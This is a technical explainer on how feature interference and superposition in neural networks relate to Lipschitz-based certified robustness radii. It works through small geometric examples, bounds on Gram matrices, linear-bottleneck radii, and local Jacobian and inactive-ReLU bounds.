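# Feature interference and certified robustness bounds in neural networks

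## Feature interference and robustness certificates: the basic concepts

Feature interference occurs when a neural network represents different properties of its input by overlapping directions, so that activity along one direction changes the value read along another. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input below a stated size can alter the network's prediction for it. Research on interference comes mostly from interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Certificates come from the study of adversarial examples, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that make a classifier err. The two fields use different terms, but both study the network's weight matrices and how they stretch or mix what passes through them.

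### Features as directions

A network processes an image or a text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of m numbers marks a point in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog's snout", that the network represents as a direction in this space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activation vector h as a weighted sum of M such directions:

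h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here v_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is how strongly that feature is present. Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis. They have found directions for languages, board-game states and geographic locations. Pushing the activations along such a direction changes the network's output, which is good evidence that the network uses that direction.

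The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked with one they admit is slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This matters in practice because every measure of interference starts from a list of features that someone has to supply. Supplying it is easy in the last layer of a classifier, where each class has its own row of weights and that row is the feature's direction. In earlier layers, researchers often estimate the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to represent activations using a few entries from a large dictionary.

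A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than m features in it, some of their directions must overlap. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it is common in practice. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B maps 4,096 dimensions to a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries. The overlaps can be small, though, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, as Elhage and colleagues note.

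To read feature j back out of the activations, one projects h onto v_j. If all directions have length 1, the result is

v_jᵀh = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_jᵀv_i)

The first term is the wanted quantity, and the sum is interference. Each term in the sum multiplies another feature's activity by the overlap between that feature's direction and v_j, so it is zero if the other feature is inactive or the two directions are perpendicular. Networks can use superposition because most features are absent from most inputs, so few terms are nonzero at once. Non-linear steps remove some of the remaining interference. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes negative interference, and a slightly negative offset before it also removes small positive interference.

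### Three features in two dimensions

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The table of all their inner products, G = WᵀW, is the Gram matrix:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| v₂ | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| v₃ | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The off-diagonal entries are the interference. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU gives the correct answer by setting the negative readings to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU still removes the false reading for feature 3, but the readings for features 1 and 2 are half what they should be.

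Several single numbers serve as summaries of such a table. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute overlap between two different unit-length directions, here ½. Features per dimension is ‖W‖_F²/m, where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of W; with three unit-length columns in two dimensions it is 3/2, and any value above 1 for unit-length features means superposition. Feature dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures the share of a dimension that feature i has to itself:

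D_i = ‖v_i‖² / Σ_j (v̂_i · v_j)²

where v̂_i is v_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. In the example D_i = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ for each feature, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. A feature with a dimension of its own would have D_i = 1. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions along one line have ½ each.

One of these summaries can change while the others stay the same. If four unit-length directions in the plane form two opposite pairs, one along each axis, then features per dimension is 2, every D_i is ½ and the mutual coherence is 1. If the directions instead lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the first two values are unchanged, but the coherence falls to about 0.71. Coherence measures the overlap of the worst pair, while the other two measure crowding, so a claim that "interference" varies with some other quantity is hard to interpret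 without knowing which measure the researcher used.

All three arrangements are also tight frames, which are sets of directions spread so evenly that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The multiple is 3/2 for the three spokes and 2 for the sets of four. Such a W stretches every direction of the plane equally.

The example also shows why researchers connected interference with attacks. Suppose the strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ of the three features are themselves the input, and the network stores them as Wx. The reading of feature 1 is then x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. Without superposition, the reading would depend only on x₁, so an input change of length ε could move it by at most ε. With superposition, an attacker can change all three inputs together and move it by about 1.22ε. Elhage and colleagues argued that off-diagonal entries make this kind of attack possible in general, and their toy networks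 became more vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues add that although natural inputs seldom activate many interfering features at once, an attacker can build inputs that do.

### From a margin to a radius

An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that changes a classifier's prediction although a person would still give it the original label. The size of δ must stay below some limit ε and is usually measured here by Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, traces the subject to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group already suspected that the successive layers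 of a deep network can greatly amplify a small difference, which is the cause that certificates address.

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on this amplification. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. This is the global constant. A local constant covers only the pairs within some region, such as a small ball around one image, and is never larger than the global one. For a linear layer, in the Euclidean norm, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. For a smooth non-linear function on a region without gaps or dents, L is the largest spectral norm that its Jacobian reaches there. (The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input at one point.)

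The overlaps and lengths of the feature directions exactly determine the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer x → Wx. This constant is the spectral norm of W, whose square is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix G. For the three spokes, that eigenvalue is 3/2, so the Lipschitz constant is √1.5, about 1.22. The connection is much less direct in a deep network, which contains many maps with non-linear steps between them.

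A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up. If the scores cannot change quickly, a wide margin cannot close over a short distance, and this is the whole idea of the certificate. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive it in a few lines. The difference between two scores is the product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in one place, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2. An input change of length ‖δ‖ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖, so it moves the difference by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

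certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama gave an early statement of the result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), where they called the protected region around an input its "guarded area".

Suppose the margin is 0.8 and L = 2. The radius is then 0.8/(1.414 × 2), or about 0.283. A change of length 0.2 can reduce the margin by at most 1.414 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.566, which leaves at least 0.234, so the prediction stays the same. At length 0.3 the bound on the reduction is 0.849, which is more than the margin, so the formula no longer guarantees the prediction. The prediction may still hold at 0.3, or even at 3, since the formula doesn't show where it flips.

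The margin and the Lipschitz constant L alone cannot certify a larger radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) explains that for any margin and any L, there is a function with that Lipschitz constant whose top score falls by half the margin, and whose runner-up rises by half the margin, at exactly the certified distance. Certifying a larger radius for a given network requires either a smaller valid value of L or information about the network beyond L and the margin.

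### The product of the layers

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and people use upper bounds instead. An overestimate of L shrinks the radius but leaves the proof intact, while an underestimate inflates the radius and can invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping power iteration early causes this inflation, because this standard routine for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below.

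The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the bounds for each layer. If one layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together multiply it by at most L₁L₂. ReLU never increases the distance, so for an ordinary feed-forward network with ReLU the bound is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

The trouble is that the product multiplies worst cases that may never coincide. Let one layer double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let the next halve the first and double the second. Each has spectral norm 2, and the product is 4. Together they do nothing at all, and the true constant is 1. A margin of 0.8 deserves a radius of 0.566 here, and the product bound certifies 0.141. In deeper networks the loss compounds. Luo and colleagues report a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for layers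 that each stretch mainly one direction. If those directions are random and unrelated from layer to layer, the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π for every pair of neighbouring layers, which at ten layers comes to roughly 30,000. (In trained networks the directions are not unrelated, so this is only a guide to the scale.)

The layer product is even looser in measured networks. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared it with estimates of the local Lipschitz constant near individual inputs. For ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer image classifier, the local estimate was 235 and the product was 2.34 × 10¹⁰. With that product, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to be useful. When they trained the same architecture on heavily noised images, the network became far smoother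 around its inputs and the local estimate fell to 3.8, but the product rose to 1.32 × 10¹¹. For LiResNet, an architecture designed to control its Lipschitz constant, the local estimate was 22 and the product was 37.

The researchers estimated the local constant at 235 by searching for steep places within a distance of 0.15 of the input. A search can miss the steepest place, so the true constant may be higher, and using 235 in the formula would not certify robustness. This difference between what a search finds and what a proof covers recurs throughout the study of robustness.

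The global formula does not apply to standard dot-product attention, the central component of the transformers in today's language models. Attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Local bounds exist, but they depend on the length of the text and the size of the input region.

### Attacks and proofs

Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A classifier is robust at an input, for a given ε, if no change of size ε or less alters its prediction there. It is certifiable if some program can compute a non-zero radius within which the prediction provably stays the same. Neither implies the other. A network may be very hard to fool without there being a way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified because a simple formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, but that distance may be too small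 for the certificate to be useful.

A third quantity, attack vulnerability, is the damage done by the attacks that somebody tried. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest change of prediction. An attack that succeeds with a change of length 0.5 proves that r is at most 0.5, and the certificate in the worked case proves that r is at least 0.283. A failed attack proves nothing about r, because a better attack might succeed. A series of defences withstood known attacks and then failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones.

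The same ordering holds for a whole test set. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A measure of interference that tracks accuracy under attack may not track certified robust accuracy.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, relies on attacks. It trains the network on inputs altered to raise the loss, which measures the network's error during training. Because the search for the worst alteration is only approximate, the procedure minimises a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss. It often improves robustness considerably but provides no proof of it.

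Brau and colleagues also give an example showing that a large margin does not by itself make a network robust. For one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34 by the formula above.

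Besides Lipschitz bounds, certificates can come from randomized smoothing and solver-based verification. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority vote, and uses the vote shares to compute a certified radius that holds with high probability. Solver-based verification encodes the network and the allowed changes as a system of constraints, and a solver searches for a violation. This can determine exactly whether a violation exists, but it requires far more computation as networks grow.

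All these certificates show that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. If a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the image.

Interference depends on the directions of features inside a layer, while a certified radius depends on the margin at one input and on how much the whole network can amplify a difference between inputs. This leaves three questions. The first is whether networks with more overlap between features have smaller certified radii, or whether overlap predicts only how well known attacks work. The second is whether knowing the overlaps can tighten a certificate. A correlation would not be enough for this, because the proof itself would have to include the overlaps in an inequality that holds for every input in the region.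 The third is what such a certificate would guarantee about a system whose dangerous failures may have nothing to do with small Euclidean changes to its input.

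## What feature overlaps imply for a certified radius

In a purely linear network, the inner products between feature directions determine exactly how far an input can move before the prediction changes. This follows from a few lines of linear algebra and requires no measurements. In networks with non-linear steps, some steps of the same derivation still give valid but looser bounds.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant by the overlaps

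Take n features in m dimensions, with directions v₁ to v_n as the columns of W. The layer's L² is the largest eigenvalue of G, which is also the largest value of xᵀGx over all x of length 1. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give a short proof of an upper bound that needs only sums of overlaps:

xᵀGx ≤ Σ_ij |G_ij| |x_i| |x_j| ≤ Σ_ij ½ |G_ij| (x_i² + x_j²) = Σ_i (Σ_j |G_ij|) x_i²

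The first step drops the signs, the second uses the fact that 2ab is never more than a² + b², and the last regroups the terms. When x has length 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the absolute row sums of G, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. (The same bound follows from Gershgorin's circle theorem, a classical result about eigenvalues.) If all the directions have length 1 and coherence μ, each row holds a 1 and n − 1 entries of size at most μ. The Lipschitz constant L of the layer therefore satisfies

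L² = λ_max(G) ≤ max_i Σ_j |G_ij| ≤ 1 + (n − 1)μ

Overlaps are part of a proof here, and Prach and Lampert used this inequality to build certifiable layers. The bound is exact for perpendicular directions and for pairs of opposite directions. For the three spokes it is too high, because each row sum is 2 and the largest eigenvalue is 3/2. All the overlaps between the spokes are negative, so reaching 2 would require every pair of features to change in opposite directions. This is impossible with three features, because at least two of them must change in the same direction.

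There is also a lower bound, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), derives from the eigenvalues of G. For directions of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n and at most m of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least n/m, with equality for a tight frame. L therefore lies between √(n/m) and √(1 + (n − 1)μ).

These two limits can be far apart. Ten thousand unit directions in 1,000 dimensions have L = √10 ≈ 3.2 if they form a tight frame. Their coherence is at least about 0.03 by the Welch bound, so the coherence formula cannot give an upper bound on L below 17.3. Low coherence guarantees a small L only when there are few features.

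### The gain of a single feature

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained compress an input x to Wx and then try to restore it with the same weights:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Before the ReLU, output i is the dot product of x with row i of G, plus an offset b_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an input change δ changes this value by at most the length of row i times ‖δ‖, and the ReLU cannot increase that change.

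The length of that row has a simple expression in terms of feature dimensionality. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, rewrite D_i as ‖v_i‖⁴ / (v_iᵀWWᵀv_i). The denominator is the squared length of Wᵀv_i, which is row i of G. Output i therefore changes, per unit of input change, by at most

gain_i = ‖v_i‖² / √D_i

For directions of length 1, the gain is 1/√D_i. This is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1.22 for one of the three spokes, 1.41 for one of an opposite pair, and 1.58 for one corner of a regular pentagon, where D_i = 2/5. In a tight frame of unit directions, D_i = m/n for every feature, so the gain is √(n/m), the square root of the number of features per dimension, and it doubles when four times as many features share the same space.

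Wherever the ReLU is active, an attacker can reach this gain by changing the input along row i of G. Elhage and colleagues used these directions as their attack because it was hard to find good attacks with gradient descent on very sparse inputs, where most of the ReLUs output zero.

The gain gives a certificate for one feature. Suppose a later step treats feature i as present when its output exceeds some positive threshold t. If the output is r > t, the certified radius is the length of the shortest input change that can lower it to t, which is (r − t)√D_i / ‖v_i‖². With t = ½, b = 0 and only feature 1 active at strength 1, the radius is 0.5 without superposition and 0.408 for the three spokes.

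The ReLU also keeps an inactive feature's output at 0 under small input changes if the feature's reading is negative. In the same example, features 2 and 3 have readings of −½, so neither output can leave 0 until the input has moved by at least 0.408. In the pentagon, the two neighbours of the active feature have readings of +0.31, so their outputs are already above 0 unless a negative offset cancels those readings.

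The discussion so far has measured changes by their Euclidean length. If an attacker may instead alter every input by up to ε, reading i can move by at most ε times the absolute row sum Σ_j |G_ij|. The attacker can reach this maximum by matching the sign of each change to the sign of the corresponding overlap, so many small overlaps can add up. With 10,000 features whose overlaps all had size 0.03, changing each input by 0.01 could move a single reading by about 3.

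### The exact radius of a linear bottleneck

A reading can change without altering a classifier's prediction. To study predictions, Stevinson and colleagues analysed a linear bottleneck, which compresses the input to h = W_e x and then computes the class scores z = W_d h. Row w_c of W_d is the direction of class c.

Suppose that the network predicts class j and an attacker wants class k to overtake it. A change δ raises z_k − z_j by

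(w_k − w_j)ᵀ W_e δ

which is the product of δ with the fixed vector W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). By Cauchy–Schwarz, a change of a given length has the greatest effect when it points along that vector. This is Proposition 1 of Stevinson and colleagues: the most damaging change is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). (In their experiments, standard gradient-based attacks found nearly the same direction.)

The proposition also gives the radius. Per unit of length, the best attack closes the gap between the two scores by ‖W_eᵀ(w_j − w_k)‖, and the prediction survives until the first rival draws level. The exact distance to a change of prediction is therefore

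r = min over k ≠ j of (z_j − z_k) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_j − w_k)‖

No attack within r can succeed, but some attack just beyond it does, so r is the largest radius that can be certified. The class that can overtake j with the smallest input change is not always the runner-up, because a lower-scoring class may gain on j faster as the input changes. Alongside their proposition, Stevinson and colleagues caution that an attack aimed at a particular class may need a larger change than the formula gives for that class, because the target must beat every other class as well as j.

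In their corollary, the best attack changes each input i in proportion to v_iᵀ(w_k − w_j), where v_i is the encoder direction for that input. Interference therefore lets an attacker also use inputs for unrelated classes, except those whose features overlap equally with j and k, which makes the difference zero.

The formula depends on W_e as well as the class directions. In the synthetic task that Stevinson and colleagues studied, training roughly aligned the encoder directions with the class directions, so one table of overlaps described both. When the two differ, the overlaps among the class directions alone do not determine the radius. The relevant table is then W_dW_e, as Shi and colleagues point out for linear readouts in general.

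### Four layouts

To see how interference affects the radius, let the encoder be W and the readout Wᵀ, so the scores are Gx, where G = WᵀW. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, so the scores are the first column of G. All feature directions are unit vectors in a plane. Because the map from x to Gx applies both W and Wᵀ, its Lipschitz constant is the largest eigenvalue of G, not its square root. Each layout is a tight frame, so this eigenvalue is n/m.

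| Layout | Scores | Margin | L | Exact radius | Certificate from L | Certificate from row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Three at 120° | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.530 |
| Four as a square | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Five as a pentagon | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691 | 2.5 | 0.372 | 0.195 | 0.151 |

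The sixth column is the global certificate, margin/(√2·L). The last column replaces L with the largest absolute row sum, as someone who knew only the sizes of the overlaps would.

In the second row, the three spokes interfere with one another, but the network still predicts the same class for every input as a network without superposition. The score of class 1 is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, which equals 1.5x₁ − ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The other two scores have the same form, so interference subtracts the same amount from all three and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same thing happens whenever m + 1 features are spread evenly in m dimensions, such as an opposite pair on a line or a tetrahedron in three-dimensional space.

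Those overlaps still harm a network that has to reconstruct its feature values. Shi and colleagues note that if all three spokes are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. A classifier that picks the strongest feature is unaffected, because neither input has a single strongest feature. So whether an overlap does harm depends on what the later layers compute.

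In the square, superposition does reduce robustness. The scores are x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄ and their negatives. Without superposition, an attacker has to lower x₁ by 0.5 and raise x₂ by 0.5, a change of length 0.707. In the square, the attacker can lower x₁ and x₄ by 0.25 each and raise x₂ and x₃ by 0.25 each. This brings both leading scores to 0.5 with a change of length 0.5, but it makes x₄ negative. If feature strengths could never be negative, the shortest successful change would have length 0.577, so part of the lost robustness depends on inputs that may not occur.

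The pentagon loses further robustness because its neighbouring directions overlap positively. The active feature therefore raises the scores of two competing features, which reduces the margin to 0.691.

In both layouts the global certificate shrinks more than the true radius does. The certificate uses √2·L as the maximum rate at which the gap between two scores can close, which is 2.83 for the square and 3.54 for the pentagon. The gaps that determine the true radius close at rates of only 2.00 and 1.86, so the certificate covers 71% of the true radius in the square and 53% in the pentagon. Brau and colleagues show the general pattern, in which the certificate falls short of the true distance wherever the difference between the scores changes more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows. For the three spokes, the actual rate equals the maximum.

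For any tight frame of unit directions with one active feature of strength 1, the formulas reduce to

exact radius = √((1 − g)/2) · √(m/n)

certificate from L = exact radius · √((1 − g) · m/n)

where g is the largest overlap, counted with its sign, between the active feature and another. Crowding enters through m/n and appears in both lines, so it shrinks the radius and then loosens the certificate again. A negative g can offset it, as it does exactly for the three spokes.

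The sign of g affects both the exact radius and the certificate. Reversing one of the two inactive spokes puts the directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. This leaves every absolute overlap unchanged, along with the coherence, all the D_i, the number of features per dimension and L, but it changes the active feature's overlap with one rival from −½ to +½. The exact radius drops from 0.707 to 0.408 and the certificate from 0.707 to 0.236. Coherence also ranks the square (1) and the pentagon (0.81) in the wrong order, because the pentagon has the smaller radius despite its lower coherence.

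The radii also depend on the norm. If the attacker may alter every input by up to ε, the exact radii of the four layouts are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.191. The Lipschitz constant L in this norm is the largest absolute row sum, and the certificate becomes margin/(2L), which gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.107. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* includes this case. The three spokes still have the same true radius as the perpendicular pair, but their certified radius is now smaller.

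### Certificates that include the class directions

Most of what the global certificate loses in these layouts is recoverable. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* contains a second certificate that uses the last layer's weights directly. Let L_sub bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. Then the prediction cannot change within

min over k ≠ j of (z_j − z_k) / (L_sub · ‖w_j − w_k‖)

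This holds for any network that ends in a linear layer, however non-linear the earlier layers are. The overlap enters through ‖w_j − w_k‖² = ‖w_j‖² + ‖w_k‖² − 2w_jᵀw_k. When two classes have strongly overlapping directions, their scores rise and fall together, so the difference between them is harder to change. For a given L_sub and margin, a positive overlap therefore enlarges the certified radius. In the layouts above, the overlap also reduced the margin, and that effect was stronger.

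This certificate gives the exact radius for all four layouts. In the pentagon, for example, L_sub is 1.58 and the distance between neighbouring directions is 1.18, which gives 0.691/1.86, or 0.372. The certificate is exact because a tight frame stretches every direction of the plane equally, so the encoder's worst-case stretch is also its actual stretch. An encoder that stretched some directions more than others would reintroduce some of the slack.

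A still sharper version uses a separate Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) takes this approach and treats the whole network's constant as a relatively crude substitute. In a linear bottleneck, the pairwise constant is ‖W_eᵀ(w_j − w_k)‖, and the certificate is exact for every choice of weights. In a deep network, the certificate first requires finding a valid upper bound on the constant for each pair.

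In practice, most of the slack comes from the bound on the layers before the class directions. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama estimated the losses for a small image classifier trained without regularisation, using the certificate with the class directions. Their computed bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. Using the slope near each input instead of the global one would have gained another factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the result and the smallest successful attack they found. These figures are estimates because all the slopes came from searches. They suggest that using the overlaps between class directions can improve a certificate somewhat, but cannot make up for a poor bound on the earlier layers.

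### Why overlaps alone cannot fix a certificate

If the columns of W are perpendicular and each has length 10, there is no interference, so the coherence is 0 and every D_i is 1. But the layer x → Wx stretches every input tenfold, so L = 10. With columns of length 1, L would be 1. If the later layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the margin is 1, the certified radius is 0.071 for columns of length 10 and 0.707 for columns of length 1.

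Shrinking the columns alone does not fix this, because the margin shrinks too. In a linear network without offsets, dividing all the weights of a layer by 10 divides both L and the margin by 10, so the radius stays the same. *LiST* (2026), a method for training networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, uses this equivalence. Its loss divides the scores by a constant τ, called the temperature, and the method treats this as multiplying L by 1/τ. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) similarly argues that a larger L does not improve the radius, since one can always split an encoder with Lipschitz constant L into a multiplication by L and a network with Lipschitz constant 1.

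Prach and Lampert report that dividing each layer of a trained network by a bound on its Lipschitz constant makes the network certifiable. It also shrinks the range of the network's outputs by the product of these bounds, and the results are poor. They think training has to include the constraint from the start, so that the network can learn wide margins within it.

Scaling every column by the same factor leaves the radius unchanged, but unequal column lengths affect it. For example, if two perpendicular columns have lengths 10 and 1, the scores Gx are 100x₁ and x₂. When only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the scores are 0 and 1. Raising x₁ by 0.01 makes them equal, so the exact radius is about 0.01. When only feature 1 is active, with the same strength, the radius is almost 1. The radii differ by a factor of about 100 even though the two features do not interfere.

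Any measure made of cosines omits these lengths. Stevinson and colleagues summarise the interference in image classifiers by the mean absolute cosine between class directions, which also omits the signs. For the three spokes, this mean is ½ both before and after the reversal that cut the true radius from 0.707 to 0.408. Their analysis of individual attacks uses the full inner products, including lengths and signs, and is closer to what the exact radius requires.

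## What the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries can and cannot certify

In a linear network, one table of overlaps describes the response to every input. In a non-linear network the response varies with the input, so the Jacobian J(x), with one row per output coordinate and one column per input coordinate, replaces the table. In the toy network x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), J(x) keeps the rows of G = WᵀW whose outputs are positive and sets the rest to zero, so its off-diagonal entries are interference. Small off-diagonal entries certify nothing on their own, but some valid certificates include these entries.

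### The choice of basis

The distinction between diagonal and off-diagonal entries is meaningful only if output i and input i represent the same thing. They do in the toy network, where output i is the reconstruction of feature i. A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 pixel values to 10 scores, so its Jacobian is a 10 × 3,072 matrix with no meaningful diagonal. To define one, a researcher has to choose feature directions at one layer and at a later layer, match them up, and express the Jacobian between those layers in terms of the matched directions.

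A different choice of input and output axes gives the same network different off-diagonal entries. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds perpendicular axes for the input and for the output that make all of these entries zero, leaving only the stretch factors on the diagonal. Rotating the axes does not change the spectral norm, which the certificate uses.

The size of a Jacobian's off-diagonal entries does not determine its norm. A 45° rotation, with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), has off-diagonal entries as large in magnitude as its diagonal ones, but its norm is 1 because a rotation preserves lengths. The matrix diag(10, 10) has a norm of 10 even though its off-diagonal entries are zero, so for the same margin its certified radius is a tenth of the rotation's.

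Off-diagonal entries give an upper bound on ‖J‖ when the diagonal is also known. If O is the off-diagonal part of J, then by the triangle inequality ‖J‖ is at most the largest diagonal entry (in absolute value) plus ‖O‖. For example, if no diagonal entry exceeds 1 in absolute value and ‖O‖ is at most 0.2, then ‖J‖ is at most 1.2. The bound can be loose (for the rotation it gives 1.41 instead of 1), but it is valid at the point where J was measured.

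### From one point to a ball

A certificate covers every input within some distance of x, so it needs the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in that ball. The value at the centre can be far smaller. Suppose the gap between two class scores is

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1000(x − 0.01))

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and its derivative is 0. The prediction changes just beyond x = 0.011, although dividing the margin by its slope at x = 0 would suggest an infinite radius. The ReLU that causes the change is off at x = 0, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian there.

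Sampling more points does not remove the problem. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes CLEVER, a well-known score that samples gradients at random around an input and uses extreme-value statistics to extrapolate to the largest one. Like the searches described earlier, CLEVER can underestimate the maximum, so a certificate needs an upper bound.

### Units that cannot switch on

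One kind of upper bound starts from the units that stay constant throughout the ball. In 2021, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, built such a bound into training. Their method has three steps:

1. Propagate the ball through the network as a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the input of every ReLU.
2. Find the ReLUs whose upper limit is zero or less. These output zero everywhere in the ball, so delete their rows from the weight matrix before them and their columns from the matrix after them.
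3. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting a row or column never raises a spectral norm, so the resulting bound never exceeds the ordinary product bound. To create more constant units, Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU at a learnable upper threshold, above which its output is also constant. This let them remove more than 45% of rows and columns.

Their benchmark results are now out of date. On CIFAR-10, for changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255 (about 0.14), certified robust accuracy was 54.3% with ReLU, against 51.3% for the best earlier method on the same architecture. With MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, it was 60.7%. Most of the gain came from training. Applying the local bound to a network already trained with the earlier method raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. The general reason, according to Brau and colleagues,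 is that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not move the decision boundary away from the inputs.

The pentagon from the earlier four layouts shows what this kind of bound does with interference. If all five outputs can be positive, the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to x′ is 2.5. If only one can, it is the length of one row of G, or 1.58. For a general set S of outputs that can become positive, a tight frame of n unit directions in m dimensions gives

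L² ≤ (n/m) · λ_max(G_S)

where G_S is the part of the Gram matrix that contains only the features in S. Overlaps between two outputs that stay off drop out. With two neighbouring outputs of the pentagon, which overlap by 0.31, the bound is 1.81. With two that are not neighbours, and overlap by −0.81, it is 2.13. The factor n/m remains even when a single output is active, because an attacker can still change all the inputs that interfere with it.

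This makes low coherence more useful than it was in the global bound. Suppose 10,000 unit directions form a tight frame in 1,000 dimensions with a coherence of 0.05. If all the outputs can be positive, L is 10, but the coherence formula only bounds it by about 500. If at most 20 can be positive anywhere in the ball, then λ_max(G_S) is at most 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and L is at most about 4.4.

A proof also has to show that the other outputs stay off, and interference makes this harder. If feature 1 of the pentagon is active with strength 1 and every output has an offset of −0.5, the two neighbouring outputs have readings of −0.19 before the ReLU. They cannot become positive until the input has moved by 0.12, so the constant of 1.58 is valid only up to that distance. With no offset, the neighbours are already on, and the constant is 2.13. An offset more negative than −0.5 would increase the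 distance beyond 0.12 but would also weaken the reading of feature 1, which the offset of −0.5 has already halved.

Each output unit in the toy network represents one feature, but in most trained networks a feature is spread over many neurons, and its absence makes none of them inactive. The method of Huang and colleagues deletes neurons, so sparse features help only if they also keep neurons constant.

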